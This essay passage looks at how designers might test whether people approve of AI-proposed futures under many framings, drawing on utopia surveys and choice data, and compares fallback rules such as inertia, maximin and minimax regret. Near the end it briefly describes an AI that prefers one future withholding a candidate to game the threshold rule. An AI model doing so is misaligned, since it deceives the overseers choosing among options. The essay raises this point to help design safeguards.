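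Debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If that holds for debates about futures, a model that favors a plan would argue more persuasively for it than against it, even if designers use copies of the same model as advocate and critic. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Designers therefore cannot check whether a critic is arguing as well as it can just by asking a judge to rate the quality of its arguments.

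For undecided futures, cooperation may be more useful than another round of argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two sides work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify, which improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. The critic and the advocate of the third future could look for the point that accounts for the gap between 0.3 and 0.8. Evidence from existing agencies might narrow that interval if they disagree about how often the agency would cut people's incomes, but more evidence won't settle the matter if they agree on the likely cuts and disagree about how much security is worth without a right of appeal.

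## Surveys and records of choice: how much survives the test

The main practical objection to the invariance test is that almost nothing would pass it. Suppose a good future has a 99% chance of approval under each framing, independently of the others. Its chance of approval under all n framings is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 framings and 0.7% for 500. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a risk of refusal under each framing of about 1 in 950 for 100 framings, and 1 in 4,700 for 500.

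Framings of the same future share facts, words and readers, so their verdicts are usually correlated. In the table, each framing has a 99% chance of approval, and only the relationship between the verdicts changes.

| Relation between verdicts | Chance of passing 100 framings | Chance of passing 500 framings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 0.7% |
| Normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5 | 77% | 60% |
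| Twenty groups of framings, with identical verdicts within each group | 82% | 82% |
| All identical | 99% | 99% |

In every row, good futures receive an average of one refusal per 100 framings. When the verdicts are independent, the refusals are spread over most good futures, and those futures fail because a single refusal is enough. When the verdicts are identical, one good future in 100 receives all the refusals and the rest pass.

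Correlation between verdicts also makes bad futures more likely to pass. A bad future that is approved under 90% of framings would pass a test of 100 framings about three times in 100,000 if the verdicts were independent, but 90% of the time if they were identical.

Adversarial search makes false rejections more likely. Suppose a critic tries 20 rewordings of each of 100 framings and submits only the lowest-scoring rewording of each. If the rewordings err independently, the future must in effect pass 2,000 framings, and its chance of passing falls to about two in a billion. Correlation between the errors gives less protection here, because the critic is looking for exceptions.

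An AI that can propose many good futures could tolerate a fairly low pass rate. To find one that passes, it would need about three proposals on average at a 37% pass rate and about 150 at 0.7%. But the 99% figure is only an assumption. Two studies give some idea of how people react in practice, though their results seem at first to conflict.

### A survey of ideal worlds

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky reports a survey about which ideal worlds appeal to people. He took the most appealing utopias he could find in existing writings, mostly fiction, and added some of his own. Several hundred people rated the descriptions online on a 5-point scale, and none averaged as high as 4.

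In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Karnofsky said he had written different worlds to appeal to libertarians, to conservatives and to people who would like a wise and just government to take care of everyone. The respondents leaned so far to the left that he thought Hillary Clinton would have won an election among them by 50 or 60 points. He was therefore surprised that they gave the highest rating to a world where people can do whatever they want if they don't interfere with anyone else's life, and that a world centred on government "performed horribly".

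The result doesn't show that freedom made the difference, because the winning description also promised that everyone could afford whatever they wanted, feel happy and fulfilled, and have strong friendships. Karnofsky acknowledged that his wording might have hurt the government version, though he doubted it.

Respondents rated single features much higher than whole worlds. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, reports averages of 4.5 or higher for a world where nobody goes hungry, a world without violent conflict and a world without discrimination by race or gender. Arithmetic may explain part of the gap. If a description has 20 features and each independently appeals to 95% of people, only 36% will like all 20.

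These ratings may overstate how much people like the single features. Karnofsky's *Utopia links* quotes an argument from the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, that people's allegiance to ideals such as peace and fraternity is "paper thin". It holds that people give socially desirable answers about distant matters but really want to win contests against others. If so, a concrete account of a peaceful world might get a lower score than the words "no violent conflict", but one that better reflects what people want.

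An average below 4 is also weaker evidence of disapproval than it seems. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rating of 4 becomes 0.75, and a threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a rating of only 3.4. Nor does an average show how many people approve. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as approval, anywhere from 45% to 97% of people could approve when the average is 3.9.

The survey does set an upper limit on worst-case scores, because a reader's lowest score across all descriptions of a world can't be higher than their score for any one of them. Most of the writers meant their worlds to sound ideal, so hostile descriptions of the same worlds would presumably have scored worse.

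### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky suggests that ideal worlds sound bad because descriptions make them seem dull, homogeneous and alien. One of his examples is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on interests such as art, chess and tennis. Karnofsky thinks each sentence in a summary of the novel sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, yet he pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. Further details, such as a taboo on personal thanks, make the community sound worse to him.

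A world without conflict sounds dull because people get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties and form friendships by struggling together. It sounds homogeneous because a specific description tends to cover only one way of life, which will suit a small part of the population, and it sounds totalitarian if everyone seems to live that way. It sounds alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so a very different world seems to lack something.

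A reader who rejects a future because it seems homogeneous, dull or alien may or may not be mistaken. If the inhabitants in fact live in many different ways, the description has made them seem too alike, and accounts by several narrators should help. If nobody there has anything left to strive for, a reader who finds the future dull has understood it correctly. A reader who finds it alien may have noticed a real loss or may only be unused to the idea.

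The survey did not test this diagnosis, and one of its results is hard to reconcile with it. Wiblin and Harris discuss three versions of a statement about love, which Karnofsky assigned to respondents at random. In the first, people have many lovers; in the second, they are faithful to one; and in the third, they choose. None scored well. Disagreement about how to live can explain the low scores for the two worlds with a single way of life, but a world with a choice should have suited both camps. Perhaps some respondents disliked the idea of other people choosing differently. Karnofsky thinks that describing such things at all sounds too specific and always offends someone.

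The freedom-centred world resembles the one in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where people can leave any community they dislike and start their own. Karnofsky notes that such an abstract world is hard to picture and therefore not very compelling, but that adding details brings back the dullness, homogeneity and strangeness.

The invariance test makes this dilemma harder to avoid, because people must approve of a future under both vague and concrete descriptions. Their approval of the vague description also means less, because a description like "People can do whatever they want" is true of countless futures, and an AI would bring about only one of them.

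Karnofsky adds that a description of today's world could have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people 1,000 years ago, or even 50 years ago, although he thinks today's world is probably much better on the whole. If he is right, today's world would have failed an invariance test in the eleventh century despite being a large improvement. Nobody can survey those people, and some of their objections might have been fair. A medieval reader might have objected, for example, to the treatment of animals on factory farms, which Karnofsky himself, in the interview by Wiblin and Harris, calls one of the ongoing horrors of modern civilisation.

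### Describing a future as steps from the present

Karnofsky proposes starting from the present and describing what changes. His most conservative example is a world identical to today's but without cancer. Further steps remove other diseases, hunger, racism and nonconsensual violence. At the opposite extreme, everyone feels constant pleasure, which many people consider a dystopia.

One of the worlds in between gives everyone food, medical care and control over their own body and property. Technology allows far more ambitious art and games, but people still compete, envy each other and fail at careers. Karnofsky expects no single world to satisfy most readers. He hopes each reader can find a point along the range that they would like.

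Describing a future as a change from the present best keeps it from seeming alien, because readers can assume that whatever they value stays unless they are told otherwise. But a future is seldom literally "exactly like today except" for one change, because that change causes others. A world without cancer would have more very old people, so a critic could truthfully describe longer waits for care homes and more people with dementia. Most readers would probably still approve of that world.

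Dividing a change into steps also multiplies the number of tests. Suppose thirty steps lead to a good future and each faces 100 framings. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 risk of refusal per framing, all thirty pass 74% of the time, compared with 37% for a single leap with a risk of 1 in 100 per framing. If the risk for each step is 1 in 1,000, all thirty pass 5% of the time. Using thirty steps therefore helps only if it cuts the risk per framing more than thirtyfold.

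Karnofsky also argues that the world improves through many small decisions, and he prefers this process to dreaming up utopias and arguing about them. Much of modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who lived through all 300 years of changes one at a time might feel fine about it. If an AI makes changes gradually, people can judge the real results of each step before approving the next, so they depend less on descriptions.

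A gradual slide into Huxley's Brave New World might also feel fine at every step, because each step changes the people who judge the next one. Karnofsky thinks attitudes to sex have in some respects moved towards those in the novel, but that people who want to be monogamous still generally face no pressure to change. The freedom to decline a change may therefore be a better safeguard than approval of each step. Designers could also test whether people approve of the destination, though its description would sound alien again.

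### What people keep choosing

Records of real choices are much more encouraging. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2021) examined how often a cautious rule still gives useful guidance. They applied Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, which ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

The laboratory data came from an earlier experiment with 102 students. Each payment plan paid €48 in total over nine months, but the plans differed in how much they paid at each date. Each student made 22 choices, one from every possible set of two, three or four plans, first among plans with two instalments and then separately among plans with three. The field data covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone.

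Bouacida and Martin count people as inconsistent if their choices form a cycle, for example if they take x when they could have had y, and later take y when they could have had x.

| | Students | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Share with inconsistent choices | 53% | 100% |
| Share of pairs the relation ranks, among the inconsistent | 80% | 99.2% |
| Average number of options left per choice set, among the inconsistent | 1.32 | 1.31 |

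An option is left if the relation ranks no other option in the set above it. A perfectly consistent person would have one option left in each set, so even the inconsistent people came close to that.

Every household could be inconsistent while the relation still ranked almost every pair because each household had 7,140 pairs of grocery bundles. If each pair independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reversal, 99.9% of households would have at least one, but each reversal would remove only one pair from the unambiguous choice relation. The same arithmetic makes the invariance test strict, because a single refusal makes a whole future fail.

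The students' result is less impressive than it looks because they had few options to start with. The reported figures imply that, on average, about 1.2 options remained when inconsistent students chose between two plans, 1.4 among three, and 1.6 among four. For 9% of these students, the relation ranked half of the pairs or fewer.

Some of the households' rankings may have survived because differences in budget left no opportunity for a choice to reverse them. Suppose someone buys $300 worth of groceries in one period and $200 worth in another, at the same prices. They could have afforded the $200 bundle when they bought the $300 one, so that choice is evidence that they prefer the $300 bundle. With only $200 to spend, they could not have bought the $300 bundle, so their other choice is not evidence that they prefer the $200 one.

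Grocery records also don't include a choice from every possible set, so the guarantee against cycles does not apply, and the relation contained a cycle for 19% of households. Bouacida and Martin found no cycles with a stricter relation, the transitive core, which left slightly more options (1.38 for the students and 1.60 for the households).

### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, and at least three differences make the choices look steadier than the reactions to utopias.

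One difference is familiarity. The households had already bought every bundle in the comparison and mostly knew what they were getting. The people who rated an ideal world had never lived in it. They had to imagine most of it from a short text, and may have pictured its inhabitants with fake smiles.

The questions also differed, because shoppers and students only had to prefer one option to another, whereas respondents who rated utopias could dislike all of them. On average, these respondents still rated the freedom-centred world highest and the government-centred one near the bottom. Individual ratings would show whether most of them agreed on that order. If they did, people might be able to rank futures quite reliably without wanting any of them.

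Finally, the students and households faced only ordinary variation in their circumstances. The students saw different sets of plans, and the households faced changing prices and needs over ten years. Advertisers may have tried to influence the households, but nobody searched for a true description that would put a household off its usual groceries, as a critic in the invariance test would. Bouacida and Martin therefore cannot show how many rankings would survive hostile framing.

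Karnofsky's survey can't show whether approval of a future holds under different descriptions, because it compared different worlds, not different descriptions of the same world. A low rating may mean that people disliked the world, or that a better description would have won them over.

An experiment could separate the three differences by testing all eight combinations of subject (familiar policies or imagined futures), question (a comparison or an approval score) and rewording (ordinary or hostile). If approval fell sharply only under hostile descriptions, designers should reconsider which framings they admit. If approval of imagined futures was low under every kind of description, the steps from the present would be a more promising focus.

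### When rejecting nearly everything is right

A high rejection rate does not by itself show that a test is too strict, because the rate also depends on how many of the candidates are good. Suppose good futures receive approval under 99% of framings and bad ones under 90%, and a test uses 100 independent framings. The table shows what happens to a million candidates.

| Good futures among the candidates | Good futures that pass | Bad futures that pass | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
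|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 183,000 | 13 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 366 | 27 | 0.06% |

With only 1,000 good futures in the million, the test rejects 99.96% of the candidates, and nearly all of those rejections are correct. With 500,000 good futures, the same test wrongly rejects most of the good ones. The first case may be more realistic if an AI has searched for futures that win approval, since such a search can turn up many marketing worlds.

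The pattern of refusals can help show which case applies. If a good future is refused only by accident, with an independent 1% chance under each framing, it will be refused under five or more of 100 framings in fewer than 1 in 200 tests. Five or more refusals therefore suggest that something is wrong with the future or that many readers share a bias. If most refusals come from descriptions that mention the same fact, such as an agency that no court can review, designers should take them as a warning about that fact.

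Designers could also run the test on a future that is almost certainly good, such as today's world without cancer. If that future fails, the test is too strict, and its rejection of other futures is only weak evidence against them. If that future passes and all the AI's proposals fail, the problem is more likely to be the proposals than the test.

That check is too easy in one respect, because a world without cancer is so familiar. A harder check would use a real society that readers don't know. Researchers could remove the names from an account of a present-day country and give it to readers on another continent, along with a hostile account of the same country. People who have lived in both places could judge whether the readers' objections were sound. If readers often refused a country that most of these people were glad to have moved to, the test would probably reject many good futures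 for being strange.

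## Decision rules for when every future fails

A strict test may well reject every future an AI proposes. Designers therefore need a fallback rule for what the AI does in that case, since even doing nothing is a choice that leaves the world on its present course.

### Testing the present

If designers test only the AI's proposals and keep the present whenever every proposal fails, they treat the present as acceptable without checking it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) raises a similar objection to a strong version of the precautionary principle. This version requires regulation of anything that might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. Sunstein argues that it forbids every course of action, including inaction, because each carries some risk. Long testing keeps dangerous drugs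 off the market but also delays useful ones for patients who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A stricter US limit on arsenic in drinking water might have saved anywhere from five to more than a hundred lives a year, but its cost could have driven people to private wells with even more arsenic.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. In particular, they notice what they might lose from a change more than the benefits they forgo by keeping things as they are.

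In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the principle partly because it requires firms to research the risks of their products. Similarly, an AI probably knows more about its plan than anyone else, so it makes sense to require the AI to supply the evidence. But this requirement does not settle what to do when no plan meets the standard.

Designers therefore also need hostile descriptions of the present and accounts of it by the people it treats worst. They must also decide what "the present" means. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) distinguishes keeping things at their current level from letting events take their course. If a town's reservoir loses 2% of its water each year, the town must act to keep the current level, and if it does nothing it will lose a third of its water in 20 years. When the fallback is for the AI to do nothing,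 "the present" should mean letting events take their course.

Readers may also favour the present just because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of California electricity customers in which one group had much more reliable service than another. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

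Their reversal test checks for this bias. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask them whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level happens to be about right. For example, a US advisory council on bioethics worried about much longer lifespans but said it would not want shorter ones either.

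Sometimes there is a good explanation, such as the difficulty of changing over. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to allow for this. Suppose a chemical in the water supply lowers people's intelligence, and they take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will leave them cleverer than they were before the contamination. If nobody would put the chemical back to prevent this, it is hard to see why raising intelligence would have been bad originally.

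These tests work best for modest changes to a single quantity, but a proposed future usually changes many things at once. Designers could still use them when most refusals concern one feature, such as longer lives.

### Three futures that all fail

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an evaluator scores three futures under matching framings. S is the continuation of the present, X is an ambitious reform and Y is a modest one.

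| Future | Plain summary | Hostile description | Long view | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A future's regret under a framing is the best score that any of the futures gets under that framing minus its own score. Under the plain summary, for example, Y's regret is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

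All three futures fail, and none scores higher than another under every framing. Bales, Cohen and Handfield note in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that standard decision theory gives no advice to people who cannot rank their options. Returning the decision to people does not solve the problem, because they would face the same three futures.

### Staying put

Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002) studies people who do not know the probabilities of what might happen and so consider a set of them. Bewley assumes inertia, meaning that such people keep their current plan unless an alternative is better under every probability in the set. If we replace the probabilities with framings, the AI keeps S, because X and Y both score lower than S under the long view.

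Inertia also rules out cycles, because each option people accept becomes the one that the next must beat.

Bewley says that rationality allows inertia but doesn't require it. The main objection is that inertia can preserve a bad situation merely because it came first.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises a similar convention in medicine, where doctors keep an existing treatment unless a trial shows that a new one is better. Researchers usually design these trials with a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real one. Manski objects that the theory behind the convention does not justify these figures or account for how much patients lose from each kind of mistake. Inertia also does not account for the size of gains and losses. X scores 0.3 higher than S under the plain summary and 0.1 higher under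 the hostile description, but inertia rules it out because it scores 0.2 lower under the long view.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin picks Y, which has the highest worst-case score. This rule has the advantage of treating the present like any other future. It also never reverses a ranking that holds under every framing, a condition that *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) sets for filling the gaps left where framings disagree.

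The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic", as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts. Maximin compares only the lowest scores, so in this example it chooses Y, which scores 0.1 higher than X under the hostile description but 0.5 lower under the plain summary.

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, picks the future whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is X, which is never more than 0.2 below the best available score. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why this can be better than looking only at the worst outcome. If one scenario is a disaster whatever planners do, a worst-case rule may give up large improvements in other scenarios for a tiny improvement in that one. In a simulation with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1, minimax regret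 gave an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

The weakness of minimax regret is that adding a future nobody will choose can change the winner. Suppose we add a future Z that scores 0 under the plain summary and the hostile description but 1 under the long view. The best score under the long view is now 1, so the largest regrets become 0.4 for S, 0.6 for X, 0.6 for Y and 0.9 for Z, and S wins. If Z instead scores 1 under the hostile description and 0 under the other two, Y wins.

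Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is best in some scenario, a suitable decoy can always make it the minimax-regret choice. They find that measuring regret against the median option makes this harder. With so few futures, though, the decoy that helped S still works.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* argues that this sensitivity is not a good reason to reject minimax regret, because the rule never picks a dominated option when its choice is unique. That defence is reasonable when one person chooses from a fixed list, but it is weaker when an AI or a company with a stake in the outcome can add options to the list.

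Inertia and minimax regret also need matching descriptions of each future, which are not always available. Maximin does not.

### Relaxing the test

Designers could lower the threshold in steps until a future passes. In steps of 0.05, Y passes at 0.4. With small enough steps, this method selects the same future as maximin. Designers can still set a floor below which the AI may not lower the threshold, but a lowered threshold no longer represents what they originally considered acceptable.

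They could instead relax the quantile by ignoring each future's lowest score. S then passes at the original threshold with 0.6, while X and Y score 0.4. But the ignored score for S, 0.2, is the lowest in the table.

Excluding some framings has the same problem. Dropping the hostile description lets S pass, and dropping the long view as well lets X pass. Designers may find good reasons to exclude a framing after every future has failed, but they will also be tempted to look for such reasons.

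Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, suggests a more principled way to narrow the set, by requiring more confidence when more is at stake. Suppose someone has drawn 15 balls from an urn, replacing each one, and nine were black. They might reasonably accept a bet that wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white, but hesitate if the amounts are $1.5 million and $1 million. By analogy, a short local trial might need approval only under the framings designers trust most, and an irreversible change would need approval under all of them. This helps little in choosing between whole futures, because the stakes there are always high.

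### Small steps and random choice

The AI could try part of X in one town for a year and then ask again, which would limit any harm. The main objection is that such a trial may be hard to reverse or too small to reveal a fault. A trial in one town would not show what happens when one agency controls the income of a whole country. Like any gradual change, the trial may also alter what the people judging it want.

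Asking again can also cause inconsistency if some options have since disappeared, because regret depends on which options are available. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives conditions that characterise a dynamically consistent version of minimax regret.

Finally, the AI could choose at random among the undominated futures, giving S, X and Y a one in three chance each. This favours nobody's preferred future, and may be as reasonable as any other rule if the futures cannot be ranked. But the odds don't reflect how bad the lowest scores are, and they depend on how many versions of each future are listed. Adding nine slightly different versions of X would raise the chance of getting some version of X from 33% to 83%. Repeating the draw every year could also move a country back and forth between futures, with disruption each time.

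### Who gains when everything fails

Anyone who benefits from the fallback has a reason to make every other future fail. Sunstein notes that self-interested groups already use precaution this way. For example, European farmers invoke it against American competitors, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

Suppose a fourth future, P, scores 0.7 under the plain summary, 0.6 under the hostile description and 0.7 under the long view. It passes, so the AI would choose it. A company that profits from the status quo then writes a second hostile description, under which P scores 0.45, and now no future passes.

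How much the company gains depends on the fallback. If the AI keeps the present whenever every future fails, that one description is enough to stop P. Under Bewley's inertia, somebody must also write a matching description of the present, and P still replaces S if S scores below 0.45 on that description. Under maximin, P still wins with 0.45 against Y's 0.4. To stop P, the company would need a description on which P scores below 0.4, and the AI would then choose Y instead of the present. A fallback that compares the failed futures is therefore harder to exploit than one that always keeps the present.

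Maximin gives people who prefer Y a similar incentive. Other fallbacks reward the AI for manipulating the list of candidates. Suppose an AI prefers X and knows that designers will lower the threshold until something passes. If it proposes both X and Y, Y passes first, at 0.4, but if it withholds Y, X passes at 0.3. Withholding would be less useful if an independent party also searched for candidates.

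Bewley describes a similar problem in wage negotiations. When nobody can tell exactly what a fair wage would be, both sides can misrepresent their opinions. Bewley suggests that strikes and lockouts may discourage this by making disagreement costly. By analogy, designers could choose a fallback that the interested parties dislike, so that those parties gain little by blocking good futures. However, it is difficult to find a fallback that does not also hurt everyone else.

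### Fixing the fallback in advance

Designers should settle on the fallback rule before anyone writes the framings. Someone who already knew the scores in the example could get S by proposing inertia, Y by proposing maximin or X by proposing minimax regret, and could defend any of these rules with respectable arguments. Bewley makes the related suggestion that an agreed wage formula, such as last year's wage adjusted for productivity and the cost of living, can reduce the cost of bargaining.

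Fixing the rule in advance does not remove the incentive for sabotage, since everyone then knows which future will win if the rest fail. Designers could reduce this incentive by publishing a short list of fallback rules and drawing one at random after all the descriptions have been submitted. With inertia, maximin and minimax regret on the list, a company that wants S would have only a one-in-three chance of getting inertia. However, the draw may select a rule that suits the case badly.

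A fixed fallback also makes no use of what the failed test reveals. Suppose every refusal of X mentions that no court can review the agency's decisions. The obvious response is to add a right of appeal and test X again, but an AI bound to maximin would choose Y. Designers could write one round of such repairs into the rule.

Bewley points out, however, that nobody can plan for every contingency of a lifetime, because the limit is imagination, not computing power. Ignoring unlikely possibilities can also lead to bad decisions. In one of Bewley's examples, a person who ignores a small chance that insurance will become available borrows less than they should. A reasonable compromise is to let people change the fallback at any time, but apply the change only to futures nobody has yet proposed.

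### The cost of waiting

Keeping the present for now may give people time to learn more. Suppose an irreversible reform is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 compared with the present. Acting now has an expected value of 0. If a two-year study can tell which it is with 90% accuracy, and the AI acts only on a favourable result, the expected value is:

0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 4

The study is therefore worth waiting for if the delay reduces expected value by less than 2 a year. If people are already 90% sure that the reform is good, its expected value is 8 with or without the study, so waiting can only reduce it.

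A reversible trial may be better than waiting. If people can detect a bad reform and undo it with a total loss of 1, trying the reform immediately has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. This is higher than the study's expected value, even if nothing is lost by waiting.

Delay helps most when evaluators disagree about facts rather than values, but its benefit also depends on the decision rule. *Econometrics For Decision Making* points out that in common kinds of medical trial, maximin ignores the results, while minimax regret roughly amounts to choosing the treatment with the best average outcome. A designer who waits for evidence should therefore check that the rule can respond to it.

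Waiting does more harm if the present is getting worse. Suppose each of S's scores falls by 0.05 a year while X and Y stay available with the same scores. Under inertia, the AI keeps S until an alternative beats it under every framing. After four years, S has fallen to 0.4 under the plain summary and the long view, and to 0 under the hostile description, but it still ties with X under the long view. It takes until the fifth year for both reforms to beat S under every framing. The AI would have chosen X at the start under minimax regret, or Y under maximin.

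Designers who prefer to wait could set a deadline, after which the AI must compare the futures by maximin or minimax regret instead of keeping S automatically. The deadline should be earlier if the present is declining quickly or if delay would remove some alternatives.
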